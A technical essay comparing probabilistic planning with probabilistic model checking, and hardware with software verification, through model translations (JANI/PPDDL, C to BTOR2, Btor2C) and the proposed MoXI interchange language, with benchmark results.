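Planners mostly use heuristic search, which tries to avoid looking at most states. Suppose one action reaches the goal with probability 0.6, while another leads to a dead end with probability 0.6 and to an unexplored state otherwise. The second action can't succeed with probability above 0.4, even if the unexplored state always leads to the goal, so the planner can drop it along with everything beyond it. This reasoning only works if the estimated values are never too low. The search therefore begins with optimistic guesses, in the simplest case 1 for every state, and lowers them as it samples runs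 from the initial state.

Optimistic initial values can mislead the search when an agent can stall. If the corridor robot has its `wait` action again and the start state's value is set to 1, `cross` is worth 0.8 + 0.1 × 1 = 0.9, while `wait` is worth the state's own value, 1. The search takes the maximum, so the value never falls, and the search settles on waiting forever with a predicted success rate of 100%. FRET (find, revise and eliminate traps) fixes this. After each search, it looks for groups of states that the currently preferred actions never leave, and removes them as traps. Without `wait`, the robot's value falls to 0.9, 0.89, 0.889 and on towards the correct answer. The original version of FRET examines every action that ties for best in a state, while a later variant, FRET-π, examines only one per state and so has much less to explore.

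### Turning numbers into names

In the basic translation from JANI to PPDDL, an automaton's location becomes a fact, an edge becomes an action, and the edge's guard becomes the action's precondition. The property to check becomes one more action, which applies when the property holds and sets a flag that serves as the goal.

Numbers are the difficulty. PPDDL inherited numeric variables from the 2002 version of PDDL, but the planners that could guarantee optimal answers did not support them. Klauck and colleagues therefore turned each integer into a named object and spelled out arithmetic as lists of facts. If the corridor robot may make at most three attempts, the scheme gives roughly this:

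```
(:action cross
  :parameters (?i ?j - int)
  :precondition (and (at_robot start) (value tries ?i)
                     (less ?i n3) (sum ?i n1 ?j))
  :effect (and (not (value tries ?i)) (value tries ?j)
    (probabilistic
      0.8 (and (not (at_robot start)) (at_robot across))
      0.1 (and (not (at_robot start)) (at_robot crashed)))))
```

Here `n1` and `n3` are just names. The planner can add 1 and 1 only because the problem file contains the fact `(sum n1 n1 n2)`. For the numbers 0 to 3, the file needs ten such facts for addition and six for "less than". For a clock that runs from 0 to 1,000, addition alone needs about half a million facts.

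Grounding then multiplies the work, because each intermediate result in an expression needs its own parameter. The expression (x₁ + x₂) × y needs five parameters, and with ten possible values each, there are 100,000 combinations to consider. Good planners use the lists of facts to skip impossible combinations, but skipping them still takes computation.

Guards that contain "or" caused a smaller problem. PPDDL permits them, but one of the planners did not support them, so the translator made a separate copy of the action for each alternative. In one benchmark family, a mutual-exclusion protocol, the number of copies grew exponentially.

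The translator accepts only JANI models with a single initial state, no clocks or continuous variables, and bounds on every integer. It also rejects models in which automata take an action together, which JANI expresses with synchronisation vectors. PPDDL could represent these joint actions with one action for every combination of edges, but the number of combinations can be exponential in the number of automata. Klauck and colleagues wanted to keep each model's structure intact and judged that the alternatives would distort the comparison. They call the restrictions mostly harmless in practice, except for the ban on synchronisation, which existing JANI models do use. For one family of problems, they used a modified version without synchronisation.

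To translate PPDDL into JANI, the planner first grounds the model, because JANI has no parameterised actions. The translator then produces one automaton with a single location, where each grounded action is an edge from that location back to itself. The JANI files were orders of magnitude larger than the PPDDL originals.

Both translations are correct by the usual standard. Every policy in the original has a counterpart in the translation with the same probability of success, and vice versa. Klauck and colleagues also built the full state spaces from all three languages and found nearly the same number of states for almost every problem.

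### What the tools solved

The collection has 434 problems, of which 262 in twelve families come from the PRISM Benchmark Suite and 172 in ten families come from the planning competitions. No tool solved any of the 15 problems in Boxworld, one of the planning families, so the comparison covers the remaining 419. Each tool had 30 minutes and 4 GB of memory per problem. The model checkers were PRISM, Storm and the Modest Toolset's mcsta. The planners were Probabilistic Fast Downward and a version of mGPT, an older planner, that uses the I-Dual method. I-Dual solves linear programs over a growing part of the state space.

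These are the numbers of problems solved by the main configurations, with optional optimisations switched off:

| Tool and method | PRISM suite (262) | Planning competitions (157) | Total (419) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Storm, symbolic value iteration | 215 | 54 | 269 |
| Storm, explicit value iteration | 164 | 71 | 235 |
| PRISM, symbolic value iteration | 179 | 43 | 222 |
| mcsta, explicit value iteration | 145 | 65 | 210 |
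| Probabilistic Fast Downward, FRET-π | 119 | 115 | 234 |
| Probabilistic Fast Downward, explicit value iteration | 122 | 73 | 195 |
| mGPT, I-Dual | 76 | 70 | 146 |

Overall, each field's best tool clearly won on that field's own problems, but not in every problem family. The planner mGPT solved all 12 instances of the dining philosophers, a classic puzzle from the PRISM suite about processes competing for shared resources, while no model checker running value iteration solved more than nine. Model checkers equalled the best planner in five of the nine planning families but did not beat it in any.

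### Where the home advantage comes from

Klauck and colleagues offer several explanations: planners handle translated arithmetic badly, the PRISM problems suit symbolic engines, and those engines depend on details of the input file. Their tables are detailed enough to check how much each one explains.

One comparison comes close to a controlled experiment on the effect of translating arithmetic. Storm's explicit engine and the value iteration in Probabilistic Fast Downward run essentially the same algorithm, but Storm read PRISM files and the planner read PPDDL. They solved 71 and 73 of the planning problems, respectively, but on the PRISM suite Storm solved 164 and the planner 122. According to the study, translated arithmetic or guards gave the planner serious trouble in five of the PRISM families. Storm solved 57 of the 79 problems in those families and the planner solved 14. In the other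 seven families, Storm solved 107 and the planner 108, so the whole gap lies in the families where the translation caused trouble. The two programs differ in other ways, and five families is a small sample, but I find this hard to explain by anything except the input.

File-reading times support the same conclusion. In several PRISM families, the planner spent on average over 90% of its run loading the model. It ran out of memory while grounding all eight instances of Rabin's mutual-exclusion protocol. For Firewire, a communication protocol with a clock, Storm's reading time stayed constant as the problems grew, while both planners' reading times rose exponentially. In some families, however, Storm took far longer to read JANI than PRISM, even though JANI was designed to be easy to parse. Klauck and colleagues could not find the cause.

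Benchmark design explains most of the remaining difference on the PRISM benchmarks. Switching Storm from explicit to symbolic storage raised its score on them from 164 to 215 but lowered its score on the planning problems from 71 to 54. Many PRISM models consist of identical components, such as a ring of philosophers, and are scaled up by adding more. Decision diagrams exploit this repetition very well. According to Klauck and colleagues, many of these problems were chosen and designed with symbolic engines in mind. The Dice models in the same suite are an exception that supports this explanation. They consist of a single automaton with an irregular structure, and switching to symbolic storage reduced the number Storm solved from 28 to 18.

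The planners' advantage on planning problems is narrower outside one family, TriangleTireworld, in which a car risks flat tyres and can change them only where it finds a spare. FRET-π solved 44 more planning problems than Storm's explicit engine, and 35 of those belong to this family, which has 40 problems because the study added larger ones to the competition's original set. Without the family, FRET-π solved 75 problems and Storm solved 66. FRET-π's result on TriangleTireworld is still impressive, as it solved all 40 problems while the older FRET variant, in the same planner, solved five.

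The same family shows how much the layout of a file matters. A decision diagram tests variables in a fixed order, and a bad order can make it very large. A diagram that checks whether two 20-bit numbers are equal stays small if it alternates between their bits. If it tests all the bits of one number first, it needs a separate branch for each of that number's roughly one million values. People who write PRISM models by hand tend to keep related variables together, because they describe one component at a time.

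Each translated TriangleTireworld file put the whole model in a single automaton, and Storm's symbolic engine solved seven of the 40 problems. Klauck and colleagues then regrouped the variables by hand, with one automaton for the car and one for each spare tyre, and changed nothing else. Storm could then solve problems larger than any in the collection. If the regrouping lets it solve all 40, its score on the planning problems would rise from 54 to 87.

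The translation preserved every state and every probability but lost most of what the tool needed to solve the problem. An equivalence proof for a translator would not reveal this loss, because both versions of the file describe the same MDP. The grouping had to come from someone who knew that a spare tyre affects only the car, because the tools could not recover it themselves. Klauck and colleagues tried the automatic variable ordering in PRISM and Storm, and it made no notable difference.

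Planners also depend on how a model is written, because they derive their heuristics from its description of actions. Wertheim and Brafman point out that existing techniques for doing this typically need a simple declarative format. They contrast this with SDL, a newer robotics language in which users describe the effects of actions in an extended form of C++. Programmers may find SDL easier to write, but it gives a planner much less to analyse.

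### What each field took over

Klauck and colleagues concluded that moving algorithms was more promising than moving models. A model checker with built-in heuristic search can read JANI's arithmetic and synchronisation directly, without translating them into a weaker language. The group had already added FRET-π to the Modest Toolset and entered it in QComp 2019, and they extended it to other types of property for the 2020 edition. In her doctoral thesis, Klauck (2022) adapted two heuristic search algorithms to compute highest and lowest probabilities and expected rewards on general MDPs. The Modest Toolset also includes modysh, a model checker that uses heuristic search. It accepts JANI, according to its entry in ProVerB, a catalogue of verification tools.

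Less seems to have passed from model checking to planning. Klauck and colleagues recommended that planners use symbolic value iteration and support numeric variables. A planner called SPUDD had already used decision diagrams in 1999, but nobody had applied that work to goal probabilities. RDDL has integers and real numbers, so a planner that reads RDDL directly does not need the lists of sums. The planning competitions, however, took up a connection to machine learning.

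Taitler, Gimelfarb and colleagues (2022) present *pyRDDLGym*, software that turns an RDDL model into a training environment with the Gym interface, the usual one in reinforcement learning. An agent sends an action and gets back an observation and a reward. To fit that interface, they gave RDDL a `termination` block, which ends a run when, for example, a robot hits a wall. They warn that an agent that treats the environment as a black box loses the model's explicit structure, and that agents able to use that structure could do significantly better. The organizers of the 2023 competition's *Probabilistic and Reinforcement Learning Track* used this software and told entrants that they could skip learning RDDL entirely.

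The new software also changed what some rules in a model do. Sanner's tutorial includes a Mars rover that must not take a picture while moving, a rule he writes in a block called `state-action-constraints`. The 2022 version of pyRDDLGym does not implement that block, so a modeller has to restate the rule as an action precondition. By default, the simulator does not enforce preconditions. If the agent tries to drive and photograph at once, the simulator prints a warning, substitutes default values for the offending actions and continues. With the default setting, anyone who looks only at the resulting states will not see that the agent tried to break the rule. Users can turn on strict checking, which stops the run with an error instead.

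## Checking C programs with hardware model checkers

Hardware and software verification also solve the same problem in different languages, on a much larger scale than planning and probabilistic model checking. Both check whether a system can get from a starting state to a bad one. Tools in both fields rely on SAT solvers, which handle formulas whose variables are only true or false, or on SMT solvers. In *Circuit-Based Program Verification*, Chien, Lee and colleagues (2026) turned more than 12,000 verification tasks for C programs into circuits and ran existing hardware model checkers on them.

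### Registers and program locations

A digital circuit with memory has registers, which hold its state, and logic gates, which compute the next value of each register from the current values and the external inputs. All registers update together at each clock tick. The older of the two main formats for such circuits, AIGER, describes them bit by bit. BTOR2, which appeared in 2018, works with words of any width and with arrays, and takes the meaning of its operators from SMT-LIB. This BTOR2 file describes a three-bit register x that starts at 0 and goes up by 3 at every tick:

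```
1 sort bitvec 3
2 zero 1
3 state 1 x
4 init 1 3 2
5 constd 1 3
6 add 1 3 5
7 next 1 3 6
8 sort bitvec 1
9 one 1
10 eq 8 3 9
11 bad 10
```

Later lines refer to earlier ones by number. Line 6 adds the constant 3 to the register x, line 7 makes the sum x's next value, and lines 10 and 11 mark the state as bad when x equals 1. Three bits can't hold a number above 7, so x runs through 0, 3, 6 and then 1, which makes the circuit unsafe.

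Software verifiers usually start from a control-flow automaton, a graph whose nodes are program locations and whose edges are labeled with assignments and conditions. Most explore this graph path by path. A circuit has no such paths, because the same set of next-value functions applies at every step.

Each representation has its own competition. *Hardware Model Checking Competition 2025* (Preiner, Froleyks and Biere, 2025) reports that the Hardware Model Checking Competition (HWMCC) first ran in 2007 and added BTOR2 tracks to its older AIGER ones in 2019. SV-COMP, its software counterpart, mostly uses C programs that mark an error with a call to `reach_error`. A team's tool must read the language of the competition it enters, and being able to read the other competition's language doesn't help it there.

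### From a C program to a circuit

Chien and colleagues built a verifier called CPV, which takes a C program, writes a BTOR2 circuit and passes it to one of four hardware model checkers. Their running example, slightly abbreviated, is:

```
unsigned int a = 1;
unsigned int b = input();
while (a <= b) {
    a = input();
    b = (b + 1) % 3;
    if (a + b == 5) reach_error();
}
```

CPV first merges every stretch of code without a loop into a single step, which leaves four locations: the start, the head of the loop, the error and the end. The circuit needs three registers, for a, b and a program counter that records the current location. The two calls to `input()` become circuit inputs, here in1 and in2. The next values are then:

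| Location and condition | Next location | Next a | Next b |
|---|---|---|---|
| start | loop | 1 | in1 |
| loop, a ≤ b, in2 + (b+1)%3 ≠ 5 | loop | in2 | (b+1)%3 |
| loop, a ≤ b, in2 + (b+1)%3 = 5 | error | in2 | (b+1)%3 |
| loop, a > b | end | a | b |

The bad-state signal is simply "the program counter equals error".

This version is the functional encoding. CPV also has a relational encoding, in which extra inputs supply a guessed next value for every register and an extra register records whether all guesses so far have matched the program. The relational encoding works for any transition relation but usually produces a larger circuit. In a sample of 1,167 reachability tasks, one engine of the hardware checker ABC solved 794 with the functional encoding and 696 with the relational one. Another ABC engine solved 866 and 868, respectively. As with the regrouped tyre problems in planning,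 two files with the same meaning can differ a lot in difficulty, and which is easier depends on the algorithm.

For the example program, Chien and colleagues give a counterexample whose inputs are 4,294,967,295, the largest unsigned 32-bit integer, and then 5. Adding 1 to b wraps it to 0, so a + b is 5 and the program reaches the error. The trace works because unsigned integers in C and bit-vectors in BTOR2 wrap in the same way. In ordinary arithmetic, b would become 4,294,967,296 % 3, which is 1, and the sum would be 6. A translator that treated C's unsigned integers as mathematical integers would have missed this trace.

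### Getting the counterexample back into C

The hardware checker's counterexample lists the values of registers and inputs at each tick. It does not identify source lines, and it may contain values that the program never read. For example, the program does not read in2 at the first tick, so the checker can give it any value.

To identify which input values the program read, CPV attaches a counter to each call to `input()` before translation, with the line number in the counter's name. If a counter changes between two ticks, the program read that input and CPV keeps the value. Otherwise, CPV discards it. The circuit therefore contains all the information needed to translate the result back to the C program, so there is no separate file that could become inconsistent with it.

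The result is a software-verification witness, a file that lists each input value and where the program reads it, so that an independent validator can retrace the run. Chien and colleagues tested CPV's witnesses with outside validators, which confirmed 1,018 of 1,083 reachability witnesses and 676 of 698 termination witnesses.

The termination figure depended heavily on the witness format. SV-COMP uses an older format, based on automata, and a newer one, which lists waypoints in the source code. The validator CPAchecker confirmed 113 termination witnesses in the old format and 496 in the new one. Symbiotic-Witch, another validator, confirmed none in the old format, while its successor confirmed 603 in the new one. Chien and colleagues attribute the difference to the old format, which left parts of a non-termination witness ambiguous.

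Termination is a liveness property, which many hardware checkers can't check directly. But a system with finitely many states can run forever if and only if it can return to an earlier state. CPV adds logic that saves the state at some moment and signals "bad" if the same state recurs, so a tool built for safety properties can find the loop. In the example, suitable inputs take (a, b) from (1, 1) to (1, 2), then (0, 0), then back to (1, 1).

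The counters keep increasing, so a state that includes them rarely recurs, which made non-termination hard to detect. When CPV left them out of the state comparison, one configuration found 697 non-terminating programs instead of 76.

When the hardware checker proves a program safe, CPV produces only an empty witness. This affects 8,064 of its 9,483 correct reachability answers, or 85%. Only one of CPV's four hardware checkers can export a safety proof in a standard BTOR2-based format. HWMCC made certificates for "safe" verdicts mandatory in its 2025 bit-level safety track, but so far only plans them for the BTOR2 tracks.

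### What CPV could translate and solve

The evaluation used 14,208 reachability tasks and 1,993 termination tasks from SV-COMP 2026, all on single-threaded programs. Chien and colleagues excluded recursive programs, which CPV does not support. Each tool had 15 minutes of processor time per task.

CPV tries both a relational and a functional encoding. With the relational encoding, it translated 79% of the reachability tasks and 72% of the termination tasks. With the functional encoding, whose code is less mature, it translated 34% and 68%, mainly because that encoding can't yet handle floating-point numbers.

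With the relational encoding, two thirds of CPV's failures on reachability tasks occurred before it began building a circuit. CPV uses another verifier, Kratos2, to parse C, and parsing failed on the `longjmp` function, on mathematical functions such as `sin` and `floor`, and on arrays with non-constant initial values. None of the 180 termination tasks that use heap memory could be parsed. About 200 tasks in one large family ran out of memory later, during encoding.

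Chien and colleagues attribute the failures mainly to the implementation rather than the approach, which is clearly right for library functions. Recursion is a harder case because a circuit has a fixed set of registers and so cannot hold an unbounded call stack. Chien and colleagues suggest storing the stack in an array but have not tried it.

They compared CPV with five software verifiers, among them the leading tools of SV-COMP 2026:

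| Tool | Reachability, solved (14,208) | Solved by no other tool | Termination, solved (1,993) | Solved by no other tool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ESBMC | 9,631 | 391 | 728 | 5 |
| CPV | 9,483 | 606 | 1,316 | 18 |
| CPAchecker | 8,307 | 243 | 1,199 | 8 |
| Kratos2 | 7,325 | 65 | – | – |
| Symbiotic | 4,188 | 190 | 1,248 | 9 |
| Ultimate Automizer | 2,869 | 118 | 1,467 | 128 |

CPV placed second in both categories without a wrong answer, which is impressive for a tool that cannot read a fifth of the programs. However, most of its 606 unique tasks come from two families. The Hardware family accounts for 283 of them and consists of circuits that an earlier tool had turned into C. CPV was turning them back into circuits, so its success there is little evidence of how well it handles ordinary software. Another 277 belong to the Hardness family, in which every program that any of the tools solved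 is safe. The other eleven families account for the remaining 46.

The overall ranking depends on the same two families. Without them, CPV drops from second place to fourth. Of the 6,195 reachability tasks that remain, CPAchecker solved 3,491, ESBMC 2,901, Symbiotic 2,843 and CPV 2,614. CPV ranks lower partly because it did badly on floating-point and heap programs that its front end could not translate.

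CPV and Kratos2 parse C with the same code, so comparing them removes much of that handicap. CPV solved 2,158 more reachability tasks than Kratos2, with 1,608 of them in Hardness, 333 in Hardware and 217 elsewhere. CPV also runs a sequence of engines and encodings, so even the 217 may not be due entirely to the hardware checkers.

### Circuits as C programs

The tool that produced the Hardware family is Btor2C, which translates BTOR2 into C. Ates, Beyer and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging Hardware and Software Analysis with Btor2C*, describe its output as a single endless loop. Each pass reads the inputs, computes all the intermediate signals, checks for a bad state and only then updates the registers, so that statements executed one after another imitate gates that work in parallel. For the three-bit register above, the C program is essentially:

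```
unsigned char x = 0;
for (;;) {
    unsigned char next_x = (x + 3) & 7;
    if (x == 1) abort();
    x = next_x;
}
```

Btor2C targets C17, which has no three-bit type, so the program uses eight bits and clears the spare ones with `& 7`. Without that mask, x would wrap at 256 instead of 8 and first reach 1 after 171 steps instead of 3, so a tool that searched only the first 20 steps would report no bug.

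Other differences are harder to work around. Standard C17 has no integer type wider than 64 bits, so Btor2C rejects circuits with wider words, just under 20% of the circuits Ates and colleagues collected. Btor2C also doesn't support BTOR2's overflow-detection operators or liveness properties, although no circuit in their benchmark set uses either. Division by zero is undefined in C but has a fixed result in BTOR2, so the translator has to generate explicit code for that case.

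On 1,498 circuits within the width limit, the hardware checker ABC gave 872 correct answers, even though it ran only on the 1,341 without arrays. The software verifier CBMC gave 725, ahead of two checkers that read BTOR2 directly, AVR with 708 and BtorMC with 675. CBMC was strongest at finding bugs, with 389 against ABC's 343, but it proved far fewer circuits without arrays safe, 208 against 529. The software tools solved 40 tasks that the hardware tools did not, and 39 of those tasks contained bugs.

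That advantage depended partly on which algorithms the hardware tools ran. In the main comparison, 28 of the bugs that only software tools found were in circuits without arrays. That number fell to 4 when Ates and colleagues had the hardware tools run bounded model checking, which looks for a violation within a given number of steps and is the usual choice for bug hunting.

Tafese, Garcia-Contreras and Gurfinkel (2023), in *BTOR2MLIR*, avoided C's limits by translating BTOR2 into LLVM-IR, the intermediate language of the LLVM compiler framework. LLVM-IR has integers of any width, including four-bit ones, and their translator supports the overflow operators but not liveness. The software verifier SeaHorn, using its default SMT solver, Z3, solved 214 of 324 translated circuits, while the hardware model checker BtorMC solved 244. They then had SeaHorn write its formulas in SMT-LIB and gave them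 to Boolector, the solver inside BtorMC, which raised the total to 240. Most of the gap between the two tools therefore came from their solvers, and SMT-LIB, as a shared format, made it easy to close.

Ates and colleagues later ran the same pairing with a different SeaHorn engine and got 399 correct answers, 344 false alarms and 9 false proofs. They could not tell whether the translator or the verifier caused the errors. The software verifiers used with Btor2C gave no wrong answers on the same circuits. Users who combine a translator with a verifier need evidence they can check in the original language. *Btor2-Cert (HWMCC 2024 Submission)* provides it for Btor2C by turning software witnesses back into BTOR2 witnesses.

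### Moving the algorithm instead

Long before CPV, researchers had been carrying hardware algorithms into software verifiers by writing them again. Beyer, Chien and colleagues (2024), in *A Transferability Study of Interpolation-Based Hardware Model Checking for Software Verification*, did this for two algorithms, and the slides that Jankola, Beyer and colleagues (2024) presented with the study date the earlier transfers:

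| Algorithm | Hardware | Software |
|---|---|---|
| Bounded model checking | 1999 | 2004 |
| k-induction | 2000 | 2011 |
| Interpolation-based model checking | 2003 | 2024 |
| IC3, also called PDR | 2011 | 2012 |

The slides use the journal date for the third transfer, but *Interpolation and SAT-Based Model Checking Revisited* (Beyer, Lee and Wendler, 2022) described it two years earlier. The algorithm starts from a formula that encodes reaching a bad state within k steps. If the formula is unsatisfiable, the solver's proof yields an interpolant, a condition that covers every state reachable in one step but still rules out reaching a bad state in the remaining steps. The algorithm then repeats the search from this larger set. If the sets stop growing and none leads to a bad state, the system is safe.

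Nothing in the algorithm depends on circuits, yet it took two decades to be applied to software. Beyer, Lee and Wendler give reasons for the delay other than the difference in formats. The algorithm's inventor, Kenneth McMillan, had doubted that solvers could handle a whole program at once, a reasonable worry for years. A transition relation is also easy to get from a circuit, while the obvious way to extract one from a program, by adding a program counter, worked badly in practice. Beyer, Lee and Wendler first had to merge loop-free code into larger steps, as CPV does. IC3 faced the same difference in formats but was applied to software in about a year, after its success in hardware had prompted a lot of work on adapting it.

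Rewriting also shows whether an algorithm's reported strengths carry over to software. The 2024 study tested eight claims from the original hardware papers on more than 8,000 C tasks, and three held. The five that did not hold included both headline results, that the newer algorithms were 30% and 36% faster overall than McMillan's. As a group, the hardware algorithms still solved about 20% more tasks than two established interpolation-based methods from software verification.

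A rewritten algorithm can use all of its host tool's support for C, including floating-point numbers and the heap. However, somebody has to rewrite each algorithm and keep up with later improvements. CPV translates the program instead, so it can use a new version of a hardware checker as soon as that version is released, but only on programs that its front end can read.

### How much the format held back

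Outside the Hardware family, CPV was the only tool to solve 323 of 12,984 reachability tasks (2.5%). In the other direction, 40 of 1,498 circuits (2.7%) were solved only by software tools. These gains are useful, but they don't suggest that incompatible file formats were keeping a large amount of capability out of use. The figures understate the original separation between the fields, because the main hardware algorithms had already been rewritten for software verifiers over two decades.

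CPV also shows that the hard part is handling C itself, with its libraries, pointers and special cases, and a shared circuit format does not make this easier. BTOR2 is simple enough that Btor2C needs only about 2,000 lines of C++, and CPV's addition for termination takes about 200 lines of Python. A language with a clean definition could be much easier to handle than C. MoXI, a proposed common language for symbolic model checking, also uses BTOR2 to reach hardware checkers.

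Exchanging benchmarks may matter as much as exchanging tools. Chien submitted 8,459 translated tasks to HWMCC 2025, 41% of its pool of 20,532 BTOR2 benchmarks, although the organisers capped the number from each family in the final selection. Pono's developers have since made the hardware checker much better at the translated circuits, and it is now CPV's main engine.

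## MoXI: a proposed common language for symbolic model checking

Researchers sometimes re-implement each other's algorithms just to compare them. Rohit Dureja and Kristin Rozier did so for a 2017 paper that grew out of a NASA air-traffic project, in which the system's designers had cut the possible configurations from 20,250 to 1,620. To compare FuseIC3, their algorithm for checking such large sets of related designs, with the state of the art, they re-implemented two existing model checkers from scratch. The existing implementations were closed source and did not accept the same modelling languages, according to *MoXI* (2024), in which Rozier, Dureja and colleagues recount this work and propose a common language.

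FuseIC3 was 5.48 times faster on 34 properties and all 1,620 designs, but Rozier and colleagues plot it against two versions of the IC3 algorithm and do not specify which one the factor refers to. The factor measures the new algorithm's speed, not the burden of incompatible languages. They report only that this burden included a time-consuming re-implementation, which curtailed the use of model checking in the project.

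A common language alone might not have saved Dureja and Rozier the work, because they also needed an open tool. Their designs were in SMV, which the model checker nuXmv reads, but nuXmv is closed-source. They could not inspect how closely it followed the published algorithms or add their own algorithms to it.

### SMV and the tools that read it

Symbolic model checkers use formulas to represent whole sets of states instead of listing the states one by one. SMV, which Kenneth McMillan described in 1993, is a popular language for them. A module says what holds at the start and how the variables change. Johannsen, Nukala and colleagues, in *The MoXI Model Exchange Tool Suite*, give a one-step delay as an example:

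```
MODULE Delay(i, o)
INIT  (o = 0ud8_0);
TRANS (next(o) = i);
```

Engineers have used SMV for a Boeing wheel-braking system and NASA's air-traffic designs. The delay's output `o` starts as an eight-bit zero and then repeats the input `i` one step late. When Johannsen and colleagues add a main module and a property to the delay and translate it to BTOR2, the circuit format, the result is 31 numbered lines. Rozier and colleagues say it is very hard to convince industrial designers that such a file correctly captures their system.

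Nobody actively maintains NuSMV or Cadence SMV anymore, and NuSMV's successor, nuXmv, is closed-source. Most of the strongest open-source model checkers read AIGER or BTOR2, the languages used in the hardware model checking competition HWMCC. It is therefore hard for engineers who write SMV to use these checkers, and for researchers who improve them to test their work on SMV models.

### A counter in MoXI

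MoXI, short for Model eXchange Interlingua, is meant as an intermediate language between the two levels. It extends SMT-LIB, the standard input language of SMT solvers, with commands to define a transition system and query it. Many model checkers already call an SMT solver, so their developers know the syntax. MoXI also inherits SMT-LIB's types and operators, whose meanings SMT-LIB already defines.

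The three-bit register from the BTOR2 example started at 0 and went up by 3 at every tick. With an added input `inc` that decides whether it moves, it looks like this in MoXI:

```
(set-logic QF_BV)
(define-system Counter
  :input  ((inc Bool))
  :output ((x (_ BitVec 3)))
  :init   (= x #b000)
  :trans  (= x' (ite inc (bvadd x #b011) x)))

(check-system Counter
  :input  ((inc Bool))
  :output ((x (_ BitVec 3)))
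  :reachable (one (= x #b001))
  :query  (q (one)))
```

The top line selects an SMT-LIB logic, here bit-vectors without quantifiers. The `:init` condition constrains the starting state, and the `:trans` condition relates the current values to the next ones, which are marked with a prime. `ite` means "if-then-else". A system can also have `:local` variables for internal state that isn't visible outside the system.

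The remaining attribute, `:inv`, is easy to misread. In verification, an "invariant" is usually something to prove, but in MoXI it is a constraint that the modeller imposes on every reachable state. It is useful for definitions, such as "the signal is true exactly when the switch is on". But if a user wants to check that x never equals 1 and writes this as `:inv`, the tool excludes every state in which x is 1 and then reports that value as unreachable. The counter would also get stuck at 6 whenever `inc` is true. MoXI's definition treats a reachable dead end as an error in the model, but a user would notice it only by checking for it.

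A query asks whether a trace exists. The safety property "x is never 1" therefore holds if the answer is "unsat", and here the answer is "sat":

```
(check-system-response Counter
  :query (q :result sat :trace t)
  :trace (t :prefix p)
  :trail (p (0 (inc true)  (x #b000))
            (1 (inc true)  (x #b011))
            (2 (inc true)  (x #b110))
            (3 (inc false) (x #b001))))
```

The response lists the state at each step, and x takes the values 0, 3, 6 and 1 in turn. The last value of `inc` is arbitrary. For an infinite trace, the response gives a prefix and a "lasso", a sequence of states that repeats forever. When the answer is "unsat", the tool may attach a proof, but MoXI, like SMT-LIB, prescribes little about the proof's format beyond SMT-LIB's bracketed syntax.

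MoXI specifies several things that SMT-LIB could leave to whoever wrote the formula. Every system runs forever, so one that is supposed to stop must loop in its last state. A query is about infinite traces if it includes a fairness condition, which must hold infinitely often, and about finite traces otherwise. If a query names two reachability conditions, a single trace must satisfy both, though not necessarily at the same step. In a BTOR2 file with two `bad` lines, a trace only has to reach one of them. The translator from MoXI to BTOR2 therefore adds a flag for each condition to record whether it has been true yet, and makes the target a state where all the flags are set.

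MoXI lets users build larger systems from smaller ones. Johannsen and colleagues make a three-bit counter out of three one-bit counters and run it beside an ordinary bit-vector counter with the same input. They then query whether the two outputs can ever differ, and an "unsat" result proves the designs equivalent. Such observer systems also let users express any LTL formula, although MoXI has no temporal operators for writing one directly.

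In MoXI, all parts of a composed system move in the same step. Rozier and colleagues plan to add asynchronous composition, in which parts move independently, in a later version. Time advances in whole steps, so the control engineer can only approximate her differential equations in MoXI. MoXI also has no probabilities. A transition condition determines only which next states are possible, so a MoXI model of the corridor robot could show that a crash can happen but not that its probability is 1/9.

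### From SMV to BTOR2 and back

The prototype translates SMV into MoXI and MoXI into BTOR2, runs a hardware model checker, and translates the trace back through the same steps. Johannsen and colleagues tested it on 960 models that come with nuXmv. They compared nuXmv alone with a portfolio of nuXmv and three BTOR2 checkers, AVR, Pono and BtorMC, and counted a problem as solved if any member solved it within an hour. With bounded model checking, the portfolio found violations in 57% more benchmarks than nuXmv alone. With k-induction, which can also prove safety, it solved 6% more safe benchmarks.

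The portfolio includes nuXmv, so it could not have done worse than nuXmv alone. Its gain shows that the tools have different strengths, which is a good reason to connect them, but not that the translated route outperforms nuXmv. In a related experiment, Rozier and colleagues found that nuXmv, AVR and Pono performed similarly when each ran its own version of IC3, which is a decent result for an unoptimised translator.

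Johannsen and colleagues point out that many of the SMV benchmarks had been translated from BTOR2. For those models, the experiment tested whether a circuit remained intact after translation from BTOR2 to SMV, then to MoXI, and back to BTOR2. Models that engineers wrote directly in SMV would be a harder test.

The checkers never gave conflicting verdicts, which is some evidence that the translators are correct, though nobody has formally proved it. The work also exposed problems with SMV itself. Some of nuXmv's own benchmarks broke the grammar in its manual, particularly in their identifiers, but nuXmv accepted them anyway. The translator had to rename these identifiers, and it rejected many other benchmarks because of type mismatches.

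### Reading MoXI directly

BTOR2 supports only bit-vectors and arrays, so translating MoXI into BTOR2 loses the other theories that MoXI takes from SMT-LIB. Ates, Beyer and colleagues (2024) built *MoXIchecker*, the first model checker that reads MoXI without translating it into another modelling language. It turns the initial condition, transition condition, invariant and query into formulas and passes them to an SMT solver.

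On 382 bit-vector tasks, MoXIchecker solved 178 in its best configuration. The translated route solved 175 with AVR and 172 with Pono, and all three tools used k-induction. MoXIchecker is a Python program of about 700 lines, while AVR and Pono are highly optimised C++ tools. It solved about as many tasks as they did because the SMT solver handles the formula solving, which takes most of the time on harder tasks. MoXIchecker also solved 17 tasks that the translated route could not translate.

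The larger difference appeared on tasks with integers and real numbers. Ates and colleagues found no public MoXI tasks of this kind, so they wrote nine, and MoXIchecker solved them all. The translated route did not support the five with real numbers, and it approximated integers with 32 bits in the other four. It timed out on one of those four and gave wrong verdicts on the other three, reporting two safe systems as unsafe and one unsafe system as safe.

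Nine handmade tasks are too few to show how often false alarms would occur in practice, but the same cause can affect other models. One of the two false alarms was on a model of the Fibonacci sequence, whose 47th term, 2,971,215,073, is too large for a signed 32-bit integer and wraps round to a negative number. CPV's translation from C had to avoid the opposite mistake of replacing wrapping integers with mathematical ones. Either mistake produces a well-formed file, so the tool gives a correct answer for the wrong model. A translator that rejects integers would be safer but less convenient.

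The first release of MoXIchecker did not support MoXI's composed systems or fairness conditions, and it returned a verdict without a witness.

### Who uses it

Iowa State University's project page for MoXI lists five tools that use the language natively: MoXIchecker, Kind 2, BLACK, Pono and the toolchain Formally. It lists a sixth, Sally, as "coming soon". Other documents cast some doubt on native support in Pono and Kind 2. *Pono 2.0* (Perez-Lopez, Chien and colleagues, 2026) describes MoXI support as "forthcoming". The release notes in OCaml's *package kind2*, which run to version 3.0.0 from 2026, don't mention MoXI. However, according to the project page, Kind 2 has a separate build option for MoXI, so the support may exist outside the main release.

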